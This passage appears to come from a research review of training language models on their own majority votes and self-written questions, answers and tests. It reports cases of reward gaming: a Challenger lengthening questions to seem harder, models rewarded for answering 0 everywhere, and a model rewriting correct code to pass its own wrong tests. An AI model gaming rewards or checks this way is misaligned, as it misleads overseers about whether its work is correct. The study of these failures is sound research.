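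> *R*² = ε × (*s*<sub>e</sub>² / *s*<sub>g</sub>²) × (1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρ<sub>e</sub>) / (1 + (*B* − 1)ρ<sub>g</sub>)

Here *B* is the number of questions, ε is the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong, and *s*<sub>e</sub> and *s*<sub>g</sub> are the typical sizes of an error and a correct contribution. ρ<sub>e</sub> is the alignment of the errors with one another, and ρ<sub>g</sub> is the alignment of the correct contributions with one another. An alignment of 0 means the directions are unrelated.

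Suppose 30 per cent of majorities are wrong, errors are as large as correct contributions, and ρ<sub>g</sub> is 0.022, a value that Wilson and colleagues measured in one model. If the errors change only the direction of the update, the formula gives these angles between the majority-vote update and the correct one:

| Alignment of the errors | 16 questions | 256 questions | 2,560 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
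| None | 25° | 12° | 4° |
| Same as the correct contributions | 26° | 19° | 17° |
| Five times as strong | 29° | 33° | 34° |

A larger batch brings the update closer to the correct one when errors are unrelated, but when errors are shared, the angle between the two updates never falls to zero, however many questions we add.

Wilson and colleagues measured both kinds of alignment in Qwen3-4B-Base. On questions where the original model's majority answer was wrong, the alignment of the errors was about 0.0002, no higher than with random rewards. For five models, they also compared the expected updates from majority votes with those from correct answers, using a measure that equals 1 if the two point in the same direction. The estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, and none differed from 1 by more than the margin of error.

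A question's own label hardly affects how the model's answer to that question changes. At practical batch sizes, the question itself accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of them.

This also explains how a model can do better than its original majority vote. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 66 difficult problems where its majority answer was wrong. After 20 training steps on other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as expected from resampling the original model.

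In their most direct test, they started with correct rewards and changed some of them deliberately. In one version they chose the rewards at random. In the other they followed a rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. They used the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base each time:

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with the correct direction |
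|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Changes based on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Changes based on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| The model's own majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Both kinds of change made the same number of rewards wrong, but only the length-based changes gave the errors a common direction. When 31.4 per cent of rewards were wrong in this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. This is strong evidence that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number.

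Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail where many questions involve the same misconception. For example, if a model forgets to convert units in most physics problems, its wrong majority answers will all reinforce that habit. They also expect problems when the model trains on the same questions many times, because small errors can accumulate. A habit of answering 0 is an extreme case of a shared error, since it makes the model wrong in the same way on almost every question.

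Their runs were too short to show whether training reaches this state. They report results only up to step 20, while accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked after at least 400 steps. Errors from different steps already pointed slightly in the same direction. Their average alignment was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for correct ones. The theory explains the early gains well, but it doesn't rule out a later collapse.

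Training with correct answers also had a clear advantage within those 20 steps. On MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from correct answers. But it raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from correct answers. Majority-vote training had mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap, so random errors within each batch probably weren't the cause.

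### Gains from random rewards

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the votes contained useful information. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, which found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved models as much as correct ones did. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models in particular benefit from rewards unrelated to correctness, and much of the evidence for majority votes comes from Qwen models.

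Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so these gains must come from something else. Training may strengthen useful habits the model already has, such as a way of setting out its work. Some researchers also suspect that the GRPO algorithm contributes, because it limits the size of each change to the model and this limit can favour some responses over others. Part of a gain may also be available without training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, showing Qwen2.5-3B a few worked examples raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.6 to 65.4 per cent. That 1.8-point rise is over 40 per cent of the gain from training the model on its own votes.

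The same problem affects an experiment by Rahman and colleagues. They replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is what a wrong majority vote would supply. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70 per cent of the labels were wrong, while Llama models did worse once half were wrong. The Qwen results could mean that the errors cancelled out, as Wilson and colleagues' theory suggests, or that these models would have improved with almost any reward.

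Researchers can separate these explanations by training another copy of the model on random rewards and comparing the two copies. Wilson and colleagues' comparison of updates also included a random reward. It had almost no agreement with the correct direction at any batch size, whereas majority votes agreed with it closely. The votes in their experiments were therefore informative, but this doesn't show how much of the final gain came from that information.

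### Early stopping and fixed labels

The simplest way to avoid collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and tested the model on them during training. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as on the other test sets, so a small set of known answers was enough to show when to stop. Stopping preserves the gains already made, but on DAPO these were still a quarter below the final result of training with correct answers.

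They also took the majority votes from the original model once and kept them fixed as labels. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the peak with changing labels. The model is no longer rewarded for giving the same answer to every question, because an answer of 0 is rewarded only when the stored label is 0. However, training still rewards the mistakes in the original model's votes.

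Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as new votes but delivered much less of the correct update as training went on. Fixed labels could make each step less useful and still prevent a collapse hundreds of steps later. A developer who can't tell when accuracy starts to fall has more reason to accept the slower progress.

A third option is to train on easier questions. Shafayat and colleagues kept the one-third of DAPO questions on which the original model's majority was largest, which requires no answer key. The model kept improving over three passes through this data and became about as accurate as when trained with correct answers on the full set. This works only if large majorities are usually right. The selection removes questions on which the model's answers vary widely but keeps those on which it usually gives the same wrong answer.

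Yang, Xia and colleagues tried to discourage agreement directly by giving less weight to questions whose samples contained very few different answers. They also used the model's confidence to improve the votes. Together, these changes raised average accuracy on the three test sets from 51.6 to about 54 per cent.

### Labels from rephrased questions and other models

Another approach takes the label from somewhere other than the samples being rewarded. In one version of Co-rewarding, a method introduced in 2025, the model answers a question and a rephrased version of it, and the majority answer to each becomes the pseudo-label for the other. This helps when a mistake depends on the wording, but it can't correct a misconception that leads the model to the same wrong answer on both versions. A model that answers 0 to both also still gets the full reward.

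Elhady and colleagues' gains from agreement across languages came mostly from the languages where the model was already stronger. Two English versions of a question will usually differ less than versions in two languages, so rephrasing may help less than translation did.

*Co-RL* instead trains models on each other's majority votes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and model A is right 40 per cent of the time while model B is right 70 per cent of the time. With 12 samples each and ties broken at random, A's majority is right about 25 per cent of the time and B's about 92 per cent. If A trained on its own votes, it would move towards the wrong answer. When the models exchange labels, A usually receives the right answer from B, and B usually receives the wrong answer from A. In this example A should improve faster than B declines, so both could end up with the right answer. If both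 had started below 50 per cent, they would have moved each other towards the wrong answer.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested labels from a panel of other models. Each of three models from different developers answered 6,000 school mathematics questions from GSM8K. The model in training wrote eight solutions to each question, and Liu fine-tuned it on up to two that matched the panel's majority answer. For comparison, Liu also selected solutions using the model's own majority vote and using the correct answers. These were the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

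| Source of labels | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, GSM8K | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority vote | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Other models' majority | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Correct answers | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

Training the smaller model on the panel's labels produced most of the improvement on MATH-500 that training on correct answers did, and three times as much as training on the model's own votes. With the larger model, the panel's labels no longer had an advantage over the model's own votes. Liu suggests that a stronger model's votes are already reliable enough, while a weaker model reinforces its mistakes.

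These results are only suggestive, because Liu trained each model once with each kind of label. The three-point advantage on MATH-500 is 15 of 500 problems. On GSM8K, the larger model improved least when trained on correct answers, which also suggests that chance considerably affected the results. The experiment used a single round of fine-tuning instead of continuing reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the panel's labels would prevent a late collapse. The labels should at least remove the incentive to answer 0, since the model in training can't influence the panel. They would still contain mistakes that the panel's models share, and models share mistakes often enough for this to matter.

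*JURY-RL* uses the majority answer as the label only if a formal proof confirms it, so a wrong majority usually leads to a failed proof attempt instead of a wrong label. If no proof succeeds, the system uses a fallback reward that sums to zero across the samples, so it doesn't simply reward the majority. The method depends on accurately translating each question into formal language, and it can't help with questions whose answers can't be stated formally.

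## Self-play with questions, answers and tests from one model

Training on majority votes usually starts from an existing set of questions, so someone could in principle look up the answers and check the labels. If the model also writes the questions, there is no answer key. Developers can still check whether the model's answers agree, or whether its code passes the tests it wrote. But when one model has written everything being compared, the same misunderstanding can affect all of it, and the check can pass despite the error.

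### One round of R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started without any questions or answers. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained each in turn. A round has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If a share *p* of the answers match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, minus a penalty for writing similar questions. The reward is highest when exactly half the answers match.
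2. After five updates, the Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The Solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The procedure keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label. It discards the rest as too easy, too hard or too ambiguous.
4. The Solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 updates, with a majority-vote reward based on these labels.

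If five of the Solver's ten answers to a question are 12 and the others are all different, the Challenger gets the full reward and 12 becomes the label, whether or not it is right.

The method worked well at first. Over three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven sets of mathematics problems rose from about 43 to 49 per cent. Its scores on general reasoning tests also rose, although it had been trained only on mathematics.

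### Label accuracy from round to round

Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The share of correct labels fell from 79 to 69 and then to 63 per cent. A second check, with Gemini as the reference, gave lower figures and included a fourth round. The table also shows a version in which one model played both roles:

| Round | Correct labels, two copies | Mathematics score, two copies | Correct labels, one model | Mathematics score, one model |
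|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% |

The true levels are uncertain because both references are models, and they differ by 14 points in the third round, but both show a steady decline. The decline seems to come mainly from harder questions rather than a weaker Solver. The first-round Solver got 59 per cent of the first round's questions right but only 47 per cent of the third round's, and the third-round Solver did slightly better on both sets.

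The labels were less accurate in every round when one model played both roles. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

Wrong labels don't fully explain why performance fell. The 0.6-billion-parameter version began to get worse after the first round, when about 71 per cent of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter version was still improving in the third round, when fewer than half were correct. Wilson and colleagues' theory that wrong labels do little harm if their effects on the model point in unrelated directions may explain this. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-written material also reduces a model's variety or amplifies its biases.

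### Why evenly split questions get worse labels

The Challenger aims for an even split because of a result about learning from known answers. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the amount it can still learn is at least proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is ½. But R-Zero can only measure how often the Solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer 70 per cent of the time, R-Zero counts this as a 70 per cent success rate. The Challenger can also earn the full reward with an ambiguous question, if half the Solver's answers follow one reading and half follow another.

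The filter in step 3 can make the labels worse still. Suppose the Challenger writes 1,000 questions, each with two plausible answers, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If we break ties at random, these are the expected results:

| Chance that a single answer is right | Questions | Correct labels | Questions kept | Correct labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 500 | 6 | 6 |
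| 60% | 300 | 220 | 246 | 170 |
| 30% | 200 | 20 | 123 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 375 | 195 |

Filtering lowers the share of correct labels from 74 to 52 per cent, because it removes nearly all the questions that the Solver answers reliably. The drop would be smaller if wrong answers were spread over many possibilities, since a wrong answer would then win fewer votes.

Keeping every question doesn't work well either. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 per cent and the general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7. Questions that a model always answers the same way more often have reliable labels, but training on them hardly changes the model.

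### Stricter filters and longer runs

*Learning What to Practice* introduces DiagEvo, which adds two features to this kind of self-play. A separate model compares the Solver's failed attempts with those that match the label, and keeps a list of recurring mistakes. The Challenger uses this list to write new questions. The filter also requires the most common answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the second most common.

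People verified the reference answers in this study, so its accuracy figures are more trustworthy than R-Zero's. Without either feature, the share of correct labels fell from 83 per cent in the first round to 65 per cent in the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, the share was 72 per cent with the list of mistakes and 75 per cent with both features. The average mathematics score of the full system, built on Qwen3-8B, peaked at 72.3 per cent in the fifth round and fell to 71.4 by the seventh. Without the list, it peaked at 69.5 in the third round and fell to 68.0. The additions delayed and reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

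DiagEvo also uses agreement to decide when the Solver has mastered a skill. In one example, the Solver had to find the sum of the solutions to √(*x* + 6) = *x*. Squaring both sides gives 3 and −2, but −2 doesn't satisfy the original equation, so the right answer is 3. In an early attempt, the Solver accepted both solutions and answered 1. In a later one, it checked them and answered 3. The system marked the skill as mastered once average agreement on such questions passed 70 per cent. It would also have marked the skill as mastered if the Solver had learned to answer 1 every time.

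*AERO* (Gao, Ma et al., 2026) uses a different check. The model takes its two most common answers to a question and solves the question again twice, each time assuming that one of those answers is wrong. If the two new solutions agree, their answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the procedure discards the question. Over five rounds, with DeepSeek-R1 as the reference, the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell from 70 to 35 per cent, while the accuracy of labels from the new check fell from 72 to 51 per cent. The check helped, although some of the gain may come from discarding difficult questions. It can still pass a wrong answer if both new solutions contain the same mistake.

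*Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models on multiple-choice questions about videos and finds the correct answers by running programs instead of relying on a model. A majority vote over eight attempts would have given the wrong label for 57 per cent of questions with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model gave the same wrong answer in all eight attempts in 21 per cent of cases, so a filter that required unanimity would have kept those labels.

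### What running a program settles

In Absolute Zero, a Python interpreter supplies the answers, so harder tasks don't make the labels less accurate. In each task, the model has to work out a missing program, input or output from the other two. Zhao and colleagues found that this training raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, even though all the tasks involved code.

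Running a program shows what it returns for a particular input, provided that it gives the same result each time, but not whether it does what its name suggests. Suppose the model writes a function called "is_leap_year" that returns "true" for every year divisible by 4. The function returns "true" for 1900, so "true" is the correct label for a task that asks what the function returns. But 1900 wasn't a leap year, so a developer who used the function to label questions about the calendar would get some labels wrong. Similarly, a formal statement can pass a type check and still mean something different from the statement it was translated from.

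Running the program also doesn't show whether a task was worth learning. Under the reward described earlier, the proposer earns 0.875 for a task that the model solves once in eight attempts, whether the difficulty comes from a useful idea or from long, pointless calculations.

Absolute Zero's accurate labels didn't guarantee better results. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Zero averaged 53.7 per cent in mathematics and Absolute Zero averaged 52.7. One likely reason is that R-Zero practised mathematics while Absolute Zero practised code. Accurate labels also don't control how a model reasons. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero sometimes produced worrying chains of thought, and they call for work on safer training.

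### Code and tests with the same misreading

A model can also write a program for a human request and then write tests for it. Running the tests in an interpreter shows only whether the program's output matches the output that the same model expected.

Suppose someone asks for a function to "remove duplicates" from a list, meaning that it should keep one copy of each value. The model instead thinks that it should drop every value that occurs more than once, and writes both the code and the tests accordingly:

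| Input | What the person wants | What the code returns | What the test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | Empty list | Empty list |
| 4, 7 | 4, 7 | 4, 7 | 4, 7 |
| Empty list | Empty list | Empty list | Empty list |

All four tests pass, but the function is wrong for the first two inputs. More tests based on the same reading wouldn't help. The tests can still catch slips, such as code that skips the last item. For the third input, that code would return 4 instead of 4, 7, and the test would fail.

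If the misreading were only in the tests, a correct function would fail them. A model that rewrote its code until the tests passed would then replace the correct function with a wrong one, and training with the tests as a reward would encourage this.

Some general rules could expose the misreading. A rule that no value appears twice in the output wouldn't, because the wrong function satisfies it. A rule that every input value must appear in the output would catch the error, but a model that had misread the request would be unlikely to write it.

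### How often tests accept wrong code

Tests can miss nearly all the errors in a program if the model that writes them doesn't know exactly what the program should do. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), Claude models wrote small functions from short requests that left out some of the rules, such as how to handle invalid input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests for the functions, and separate hand-written tests determined which functions were correct.

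Sonnet's tests caught only 2 of 30 bugs when it planned them without the full specification. They caught 27 when Sonnet received the specification as a paragraph, and all 30 when it received a checklist and wrote one test per rule. Sonnet never based the expected outputs on the code, because a tester that sees a bug tends to treat it as intended behavior.

More tests didn't make up for the missing information. Doubling their number barely helped, and even eight independently written sets combined caught far fewer bugs than tests based on the specification. In a further experiment, which used rules from published standards such as the one for checking book numbers, tests based on the rules caught every bug. Tests by a model that hadn't seen the rules, but had been told to cover unusual cases, caught 32 per cent. In the main experiment, tests written without the specification also rejected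 a third of the correct programs, while those written with it rejected none.

These requests were deliberately incomplete, so the results probably overstate how often tests fail on clearly described tasks. On algorithmic problems with complete descriptions, supplying the specification made no difference. But people often leave out rules that seem obvious to them, and a model can't reliably recover those rules by comparing its code with its own tests.

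*Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) examines the tests themselves and reports that, on average, between 60 and 73 per cent of those written by models were correct. If 70 per cent of tests are correct and their errors are independent, a correct program has only about a 17 per cent chance of passing all five tests in a set. Its method therefore favours programs that pass a larger share of the tests, which works as long as wrong programs don't pass the incorrect tests.

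Asking the model to review its own tests is only a partial solution. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), QwQ-32B judged official test cases with up to 90 per cent accuracy, but when models reviewed test cases they had written themselves, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones. Even correct tests can leave out part of what a person wants. *DevIntent* (2026) measures how often code that passes valid tests violates something the developer intended but didn't state.

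### Adding human examples or documents

A small amount of outside data can improve self-play. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced R-Few, which adds 1 or 5 per cent of a dataset of 232,000 human questions and answers to R-Zero's procedure. R-Few gives the Challenger up to five of these examples before it writes a question, and also trains the Solver on the human data. But the Challenger's own questions are still labelled by majority vote.

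*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from documents instead. The Challenger reads one of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. The Solver answers without seeing the document. The Challenger is still trained to write questions that the Solver gets right half the time, but the Solver's answers are now checked against the document, so the label is no less reliable when those answers disagree.

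Yu and colleagues compared these methods on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, using Liu and colleagues' published scores for SPICE:

| Method | Outside data | Qwen3-4B, average score | Qwen3-8B, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7% | 56.7% |
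| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 human examples | 54.3% | 56.0% |

With the larger model, training on 5 per cent of the human data matched training on all of it, but with the smaller model, training on the full dataset was still clearly better.

The human examples also made the questions more stable. R-Zero's questions quickly became less varied, and then much longer. Yu and colleagues think the Challenger was using length to make questions seem harder or more varied. R-Few's questions kept roughly the same length and variety throughout training. This is good evidence that human examples limit drift in the questions, but it doesn't show that the majority-vote labels became more accurate.

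Huang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from mixing R-Zero's questions with human-labelled ones. The average mathematics score was 51.0 per cent with the mixture, 50.6 with human data alone and 49.9 with R-Zero alone. Running R-Zero first and then training on the human data worked better than mixing them.

DiagEvo reached 57.4 per cent with Qwen3-8B on the same nine benchmarks without training on any human examples or documents. It still relied on outside information, since a separately trained model diagnosed the mistakes and 600 labelled questions were used to choose which version of the Solver to keep.

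Liu and colleagues report that SPICE improved steadily over 640 updates. They also tested an early version of the Solver, which got 55 per cent of the questions from early in training right but only 35 per cent of the later ones. They take this as evidence that the questions became harder, but mistakes in the Challenger's answers to the later questions would also lower the score.

The Challenger's reward partly protects against such mistakes. The maximum reward is 1, but a question gets only about 0.04 if none of the Solver's eight attempts match the Challenger's answer. A wrong answer gets the full reward only if the Solver gives the same wrong answer in half of its attempts. This is most likely when the document repeats a common misconception that the Solver has also learned.
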